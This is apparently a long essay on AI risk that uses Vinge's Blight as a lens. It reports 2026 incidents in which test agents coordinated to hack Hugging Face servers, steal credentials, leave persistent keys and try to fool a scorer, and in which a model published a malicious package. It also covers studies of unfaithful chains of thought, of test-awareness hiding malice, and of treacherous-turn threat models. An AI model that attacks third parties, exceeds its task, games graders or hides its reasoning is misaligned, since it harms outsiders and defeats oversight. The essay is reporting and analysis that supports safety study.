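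That evening, one agent started what became the main message board. More than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own test but would give the group useful information. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

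Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR concludes that this, rather than stealing answers, seems to have been the main reason for the attack. OpenAI had not actually set the scorer up to look for that kind of cheating, and the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

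This was like a blight in some respects. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they used each captured system to reach others. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling a small part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They left a small program on captured servers to carry out their orders, much like the agents the Blight sent into the frigate.

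The important difference is that the models ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense. The agents also took over a rented machine at a cloud provider, but used it as a relay. OpenAI's account of the intrusion lists stolen login details, private data and code, and does not mention any agent copying a model. Capturing a server therefore gave the agents more access without making them more intelligent, so it could not lead to the kind of runaway growth that Clemmensen imagined.

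The agents also did not create new agents. Their numbers rose on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more of them for the test, and the new agents found the board and joined. A shared project spread among the agents, but in the terms of the equations for worms, it could infect only the population that OpenAI had provided.

The agents' dependence on the length of a test run, which a self-sustaining population would not have had, also explains much of how the attack ended. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every attack coordinator METR had identified. METR does not know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

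The agents left behind material that outlasted them. OpenAI had already found agents misusing the shared service and had taken it offline on 5 July. It closed some of the openings and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the service. No copy of the first group had to survive for this to happen, and the stored keys and code worked like a small version of the archive at the High Lab.

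The habit may also have persisted through training. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the attack trained during a period when agents were already leaving one another messages. If the model learned the practice then, every agent running on it would have started out inclined to do the same, but OpenAI does not establish that the model learned it this way.

OpenAI could end the episode because it controlled the computers. After an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, stopped the tests and removed the accounts the agents had created. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the main model. Air and colleagues warn that there would be no single off switch for a population of copies on other people's machines. OpenAI had one, but people took a long time to see that they needed it. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to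 agents using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The record has gaps. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators saw were small tests.

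One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That seems right about agents that cooperate against their makers' wishes. The attack is less of a warning about replication, because the agents never had to find their own computing power and we can't tell whether they could have.

### The package that reached 15 systems

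OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The company examined more than 141,000 runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

In one of the incidents, a Claude model wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public registry where programmers download code. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the package ran on "15 real systems". One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package sent login details from that company back to the model. Automated scanners removed the package from the registry about an hour after it appeared.

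Like the archive's recipes, the package did nothing until other people ran it. The security company ran it to find out whether it was safe, which is a very small version of the inspector's problem at the High Lab. As Willison describes it, though, the 15 affected systems each downloaded the package from the same registry and did not infect one another, so removing the original would prevent further cases.

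The model itself stayed on computers that Anthropic had set aside for testing. It ran without its usual filters and monitoring but still had its safety training. The defence that worked was automatic, as Moore and colleagues had recommended after Slammer, and nobody knew at the time that an AI model had written the package.

| | Palisade's chain | Hugging Face incident | Anthropic's package |
|---|---|---|---|
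| What spread | A complete model and its instructions | A project, tools and stolen access | A small program |
| Who chose the target | The researchers | The agents | Whoever downloaded the package |
| Who supplied the computing power for the model | The researchers, on machines the agent had to break into | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Did copies persist? | Yes, until the researchers stopped the test | No copies of a model, but keys and code remained usable | The registry removed the original within about an hour |
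| How it ended | The researchers stopped it | Many runs ended, Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later shut the model down | Automated scanners removed the package |

The Palisade agent copied itself only when told to, while OpenAI's agents chose their own target but did not copy their model. An agent that chose its own targets and spread to them would not necessarily have to steal a private model. It could install an open-weight model on the machines it captured, as Claude did when the Palisade researchers asked. The copies would then be less capable than the agent that made them, and they would still need machines to run on.

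## Can people still follow what advanced AI systems are doing?

Much of what investigators know about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from text the agents wrote. Such text is useful only if it matches what a system is doing, and researchers have begun to measure how often it does. They have also tried to read the calculations inside models. In mathematics, they can sometimes check a model's answer without following its reasoning.

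### What models write before they answer

Many recent language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a question. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes each new one, so the text works much like a person's scratch paper. But the model also does a lot of calculation to choose each word, and none of that appears in the text. A chain of thought is "faithful" to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer.

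Since nobody can easily observe that process, researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to particular answers. The hints included an expert's opinion, something the model had supposedly said before, and improperly obtained information. If a hint changed the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

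The models' unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints to save space. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. When this training taught a model to exploit hints for rewards, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Developers train agents in a similar way, so an agent might learn to cheat without learning to disclose it in writing.

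In 2026, Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds he put into words changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. He then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge the hints more often than smaller ones.

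Young used a second method, which counted any recognisable mention of the hint as an acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
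| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row suggests that the methods differ because a model can note that a professor favours an answer and then give quite different reasons for choosing it. The second method would count this as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 might not. Young did not have people label the cases, so nobody knows which method is more accurate.

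The study's design may partly explain the lowest figure. Any extra text can disturb a model enough to change its answer, and in those cases the hint's content had no real influence for the model to acknowledge. Such cases would matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, because it changed the fewest answers.

The results also don't show an improvement since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice its earlier figure. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit and his judge was more lenient, and perhaps because the developer had updated the model. The studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but they don't establish a reliable rate.

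People who see only a model's final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that the models suppress the information, but he had asked them to select exactly one answer, so they may have given short replies that left out the hint without trying to conceal it.

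A model's stated reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in how models answer ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when the names are swapped, arguing for each answer in turn. Something other than those arguments is probably deciding the answer. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves in this way less often, but still did so.

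A chain of thought can leave things out and still help someone monitoring the model for trouble. Young credits this point to Baker and colleagues. A model can take in a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but an agent that spends hours breaking into a server probably has to write out some of its plan. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how much people can learn from an agent's reasoning. Reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

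### What researchers can read inside a model

A developer can look at every number inside its own model, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult because training sets them and nobody writes down what each is for.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from a question to an answer. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, whose components often corresponded to recognisable concepts, and followed how these components affected one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers swapped in the representation of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used this intermediate step.

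The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The explanation was wrong, but that doesn't imply deceit. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had developed its own method for doing it.

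The Anthropic researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, the method captured only part of what the model was doing, and a person could need hours to analyse a single short prompt.

A newer technique looks for something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does so. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Let *h* be the list of numbers it holds for one piece of text at some middle layer, and let *f* be the corresponding list at the last layer, either for the same piece of text or for a later one. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in *h* would alter *f*, and averaged the result over positions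 in the text and over a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*f*/∂*h*.

They then used this average to translate *h* into words:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

Here *W* is the part of the model that scores every word or word fragment, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are the ones *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts helps separate concepts the model could talk about in general from words it is about to use in a particular case. The technique is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives.

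Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or possible planted instructions in a search result. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of representations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so these representations contribute to that reasoning rather than just describing it.

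Some results bear on whether people can discover a model's aims. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes displayed malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on its recognising that it is being tested.

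Gurnee and colleagues also found the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model trained to write malicious code. But the lens gives isolated words, so an observer who sees only "trick" cannot tell whether the model is planning a trick or suspects one. The researchers also knew what to expect from this model, and using the lens to discover an unknown aim would be harder than confirming a known one.

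Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model, so it is not limited to Anthropic's models. But the lens misses most of the features that researchers can identify in a model. Its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to the small share of brain activity that people can report. It also resembles the intuitive creature that Vinge imagined in 1998.

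### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians sometimes don't need an account of how a model reached its answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

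Many of the 700 AI mathematics papers that OpenAI published are hard to read. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt dismissed some of the writing as AI slop. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their favourite problems.

For many of the results, though, OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. A Lean proof consists of steps so basic that the computer can test each one against fixed rules. Turing's theorem implies that no method can predict what every program will do, but checking a proof is easier because whoever submits it must supply all the steps.

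The most remarkable result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spaced. Its important zeros, the inputs at which the function equals zero, lie in a strip where one coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The model produced a claimed proof that this coordinate is never above 7/8 for any of these zeros. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the theorem can be stated in nine lines of Lean. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines and let a computer check the rest.

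Most of the collection lacked complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues put the share that had them at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen had needed repairs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the proofs that nobody had checked in Lean. Even for the checked proofs, somebody still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original problem, and Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so.

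A successful check also says nothing about the version of the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

and suppose someone wants to prove that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a false proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This cannot be right, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* equals 1. They then asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true, but anybody who took the successful check as approval of the original argument would be mistaken.

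Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different calculation. They did not claim the paper was wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times, for *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. So mathematicians may know the theorem is true without knowing whether the explanation they are studying is correct.

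People had trouble following very long proofs before AI wrote any. When Tom Hales proved how to pack spheres as tightly as possible, referees spent years on his argument and still could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He therefore looked for a way to have a computer check it. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine describes the classification as an effort that no human had fully understood. Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable.

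### Why nobody can check an intention this way

Machine checking works for theorems because people can state exactly what they want to know, and the answer doesn't depend on who supplied the proof. A hostile author cannot get a false theorem past the checker unless the checker has a flaw, and what the author hopes to do with a theorem doesn't affect whether it is true.

Nobody has defined exactly what it would mean for an agent to intend no harm, and nobody knows how to prove that a large language model with useful tools and an open-ended task will never do anything its owner would object to.

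Checking an agent's work does not establish its aims either, since agents with different aims may write the same correct code. Reading their chains of thought or internal representations might reveal the difference, but Young and Gurnee and their colleagues found gaps in those methods.

The researchers at the High Lab would have needed a proof that the finished network would not act against them, but they didn't understand the network well enough to say what that proof should cover. Machine-checked proofs that each recipe would make the network faster would not have saved them.

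### Which kinds of opacity are real so far?

People can fail to predict a mind's moves, discover its aims, follow its reasons or portray it in fiction. The evidence from current models is mostly about aims and reasons. It is well established that models can give explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers, and that researchers can't interpret most of what happens inside a large model. An AI doesn't have to be smarter than people for these gaps to appear, since researchers found them in models that got many of the test questions wrong.

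Nobody has yet shown that a model has reasons no human could follow. OpenAI's mathematical papers come closest, but the difficulty may be mostly length, poor writing and lack of time. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which mathematicians can understand. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier–Stokes proof at the end of October, more than seven weeks after OpenAI released it. This fits Hanson and Sullivan's view that people could understand a superior mind's reasons with enough time, but it also supports the worry that they might not understand them soon enough.

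Some of what AI systems do is hard to follow because companies keep it secret. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it, so outsiders could not judge it. OpenAI could fix that by publishing the proof, but no company can yet fully explain how its model works.

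Reasoning that people cannot read at all remains a fear about future systems. Young cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in ordinary-looking chains of thought, but this does not show that they do so unprompted. Models may also come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was using "looped" models, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between words. Several safety experts were less worried about OpenAI's model than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

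## Is the Blight a good guide to the risks of AI?

At the High Lab, the Blight passes for a useful library until it is less than an hour from being able to spread between the stars. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named this pattern the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak because it understands that its makers would otherwise change it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating without warning.

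### The treacherous turn

Bostrom worried that people would misread the evidence beforehand. If developers saw over the years that more intelligent systems caused fewer accidents, they might reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer and give the next one more freedom. But a system that was waiting for its chance would also behave well, adding to the misleading record. The researchers at the High Lab have about a year of this kind of evidence, since each recipe they follow makes the archive easier to read.

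A reasonable objection is that a system can only carry out a treacherous turn if it becomes good at hiding its aims before it does anything that reveals them. Children, for example, lie badly before they lie well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to fool a scorer, and they left tens of thousands of messages behind. So people may well be able to learn from clumsy early attempts. But if developers simply train a system until the attempts stop, they can't tell whether it has given up the aim or learned to conceal it.

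Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a broader case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them part by part, so nobody chooses exactly what a system ends up wanting.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training while acquiring preferences that come apart from its makers' wishes later. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar meant energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
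3. A superintelligence with such preferences would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive.
4. In a conflict, it would win.
5. Developers can only practise on systems too weak to kill them. The first real test of their methods comes with a system that is strong enough, and they can't learn from failing it.

The fifth step probably matters most. Engineers usually make new technology safe by watching it fail, and if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, developers could make AI safe the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think strong systems will differ too much from weak ones for this to work. Their conclusion applies only to superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it.

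Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which resembles the Blight in several ways. Sable reasons in a form its makers can't read, runs copies of itself outside their control and works through people who don't know whom they are helping. It also releases a disease and makes itself necessary for the treatment. The story isn't meant as a forecast of events. They claim to know that such an AI would win but not how, just as someone could expect Kasparov to win a chess game without predicting his moves.

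### What comes only from the plot

The Blight's aims are billions of years older than the people who wake it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system's aims come out of its training. This difference affects what people could do about the threat. The Straumers could have avoided the disaster by leaving one archive alone, but several companies are now building advanced AI, and one of them stopping would not stop the others. On the other hand, a developer can study how training produced a bad system, change the training and try again, which nobody at the High Lab could do with the Blight.

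The novel may also lead readers to look for the wrong motive. In the story, an indifferent Power does no harm because the Zones keep it out of the way, so Vinge needed one that wanted to rule. Earth has no Zones, so a superintelligence here would draw on the same land, energy and materials as everybody else, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could kill people without having anything against them. Someone who had learned about AI from the Blight might see no sign of hatred in a system and stop worrying too soon.

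The Blight is a single enemy partly because the plot needs one. Bostrom thought that one system might gain a decisive lead and then prevent any rival from arising, and the Blight is a fair picture of how that scenario might end. It is a poorer picture of 2026, when there are many models from many companies and thousands of copies of each. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face together had no central mind directing them.

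Nothing in these threat models corresponds to Countermeasure, a cure that somebody else prepared long ago. Without it, the story would end when the fleet arrives. The Blight also makes a mistake at the beginning that the plot depends on, letting a container ship escape because it is busy with a frigate. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need survivors for their story, so they would presumably not have Sable make such a mistake.

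### Arguing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky has long objected to treating novels and films as evidence. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace his name for the mistake to a talk he gave in 2003. He set out the argument in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Read the Sequences).

Yudkowsky's complaint is partly that drama distorts how stories depict the future. He quotes Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without a replacement, although this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion. But Yudkowsky thought that correcting for such distortions would not be enough, because a storyteller has to choose one version of every detail, whereas a forecaster can say that a weapon has a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar.

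All these choices then travel together under a short name such as "the Blight", as if they were a single idea. Take ten features of Vinge's plot and suppose, generously, that each has an even chance of being right given the ones before it. The chance that all ten are right is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about 0.1%. Yudkowsky was more worried about how such a package gets onto the table at all. He said that asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, means jumping to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out. A bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits multiply them by about 3 × 10²⁹. He seems to have picked the figures for effect, but the point holds for smaller ones. Most of the work of finding a true answer goes into deciding which possibilities deserve attention, and a famous story skips that work.

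Yudkowsky describes a discussion of the intelligence explosion in which someone said that Vinge didn't seem to think connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much. The person cited Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* but isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's capabilities. He thought it would be fair to say that Vinge had chosen to portray Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's real forecast. By that standard, the Blight is weak evidence of what Vinge expected, and his 1993 essay is better evidence.

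Defenders of fiction can rightly reply that a story may show that something is possible without showing that it is likely, and that this is sometimes all an argument needs. The High Lab is a counterexample to the claim that a project must be safe if every step in it looks safe, no matter how often such things happen. But a story only shows that its author could imagine something without an obvious contradiction, and Vinge also imagined faster-than-light travel and a galaxy whose physics varies with distance from the centre. The High Lab works as a counterexample because, even without the archive, ordinary facts about programs can explain why harmless steps can add up to a harmful system, and once somebody has given that explanation, the argument no longer needs the novel.

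Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable more or less as Yudkowsky's essay recommends, putting the argument in separate chapters and warning that the details are invented. Readers will probably still remember Sable better than the argument, and Yudkowsky said in 2007 that a film can influence people's judgement even when nobody believes it.

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing from fiction is that people stop using their own imaginations. Anyone who starts from the Blight will ask whether a hostile mind might take over and how to stop it, but other accounts of AI risk don't involve a hostile mind.

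### Losing control without an enemy

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They think economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, spend money and complain, but also because these institutions have needed people to do the work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them for long.

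AI could remove that need. Each firm or ministry that replaces workers with cheaper and better machines is behaving sensibly. Over time, though, a growing share of income goes to the machines' owners or to expanding the machines further, and people's wages give them less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues compare the political effects to those in states that live on oil, where the government has less reason to listen to its citizens because its revenue doesn't depend on their work. People could lose influence over culture too, if machines came to produce most of what they read and hear and provided much of their company.

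The changes would also reinforce one another. Wealth from automated firms can buy political influence, which can then lead to laws that favour more automation. People normally use one institution to restrain another, for instance by voting for limits on companies, but this gets harder when they are losing influence over all of them at once. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become irreversible and might leave people unable to secure even what they need to live.

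The obvious objection is that people would have capable, loyal AI advisers by then and could ask them how to keep control. But each adviser would serve its own owner. A company director might get correct advice that she would lose the business if she kept people in charge, and every other director might get the same advice. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can coordinate while they still have the power to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how far the process has gone. Their theory is also hard to test, because early disempowerment would look much like ordinary economic change.

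The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is almost the reverse of the Blight, with no moment when an AI wakes and no fleet to watch for. Chislenko's "friendly perversion" of 1996 is a much closer precedent, since he imagined a program acquiring the world through useful services and legal purchases. But he still expected a mind to do the acquiring, while Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires only competition.

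### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much more of the picture. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call both technologies normal, despite their enormous effects on the world, because people adapted to them over decades and stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting them. Methods may improve very quickly while adoption stays slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and reorganize work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or customers demand proof that a system works.

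"AI as Normal Technology" argues that "superintelligence" is a confused idea because intelligence isn't one quantity that a machine can have more of. It argues that what matters for safety is power, meaning the ability to change the world. People are powerful today because of their tools and institutions, and hardly because their brains have improved. A very capable system need not get much power if its owners limit its access, monitor it and keep ways of stopping it, and they can do this without proving that it has good intentions. The paper regards a treacherous turn as speculative and prefers making society resilient, which also helps against accidents and criminals. It opposes restricting AI to a few trusted developers because a failure at one of them would then affect everyone.

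The Hugging Face incident is a single case and can't settle the matter, but it offers some evidence for both sides. Ordinary measures ended it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But controls protect people only if someone applies them, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an early warning. The agents also took over servers within hours, which leaves little time for the slow, careful adoption that their essay relies on.

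The political scientist Henry Farrell reaches a similar view. In an essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, written shortly after Vinge died in 2024, he traces both sides of Silicon Valley's argument about AI to Vinge's 1993 paper. One side fears that uncontrollable machines will crush humanity, and the other hopes that people enhanced by AI will spread through the cosmos. Farrell calls this choice "Vinge's Fork" and thinks it overdramatizes a much older worry about whether people can understand the societies they have made. He compares AI systems to markets and bureaucracies, which nobody fully understands either, and which people moderate by setting one against another. He does not think AI systems have wills of their own or are agents of some chaos beyond reason.

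Comparing AI to markets is useful because it shows that something people cannot understand need not be a mind. The comparison fits language models less well than it did in 2024, because language models have written out plans for fooling a scorer, which markets don't do. Even someone who denies that the agents in July had wills can find their behavior easier to predict by asking what they were trying to achieve.

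### Vinge's future without a Singularity

Vinge also considered that he might be wrong about the Singularity. In February 2007 he gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He began his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), by writing that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He then supposed that nobody ever works out how to write the software for it.

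In this future, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly. For example, a bug in a fully automatic control system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Manufacturers stop improving hardware because nobody can put better hardware to use, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts are asking what happened to the Singularity. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. AI systems that write working code and prove theorems make his starting point look less likely now than it did in 2007.

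He sketched three ways the human story might continue from there:

- In "A Return to MADness", governments go back to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it, and one bad afternoon ends civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls gently, living standards rise everywhere, and people have thousands of years in which to try things out.
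- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters knock civilisation down repeatedly and it recovers each time, unless one of them kills everybody.

Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He singled out nuclear war among the dangers, though he didn't rank them. He thought people had become preoccupied with nuclear terrorism and had forgotten that between 1970 and 1990 tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days, perhaps without anyone deciding on it. He could think of no other threat in which human genius was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". He considered a return to mutually assured destruction very plausible, particularly under environmental stress. He also asked how close technology was to giving "irritable individuals" the power to kill everyone, but couldn't answer.

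According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2007), Vinge's main concern was that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet. He wanted self-sufficient settlements elsewhere, and argued that no programme for sending people into space was serious unless it first made launches at least ten times cheaper. In the long run, separate settlements could compare their histories by radio, as doctors compare patients, and learn which risks are deadly without all of them taking those risks.

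Vinge excluded superintelligence from the talk by assumption, so the talk doesn't show that he feared nuclear war more than a Blight. Still, to think about the future, the Blight's creator compared three stories, none of which had a villain, and asked how plausible each one was.

### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Vinge's novel has become training data for language models, along with fiction about murderous computers and articles about how AI might deceive its makers. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave and then behaves that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a system pursues things its makers or users don't want.

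In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and only the material about AI differed. The first model got ordinary web text. The second got text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The third got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems facing a difficult choice acted badly, and the fourth got the same mix but with AI systems that acted well.

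Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, told each model that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to pick one of two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles. None were written for the scenarios drawn from textbooks, so these test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

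| What the model read about AI | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

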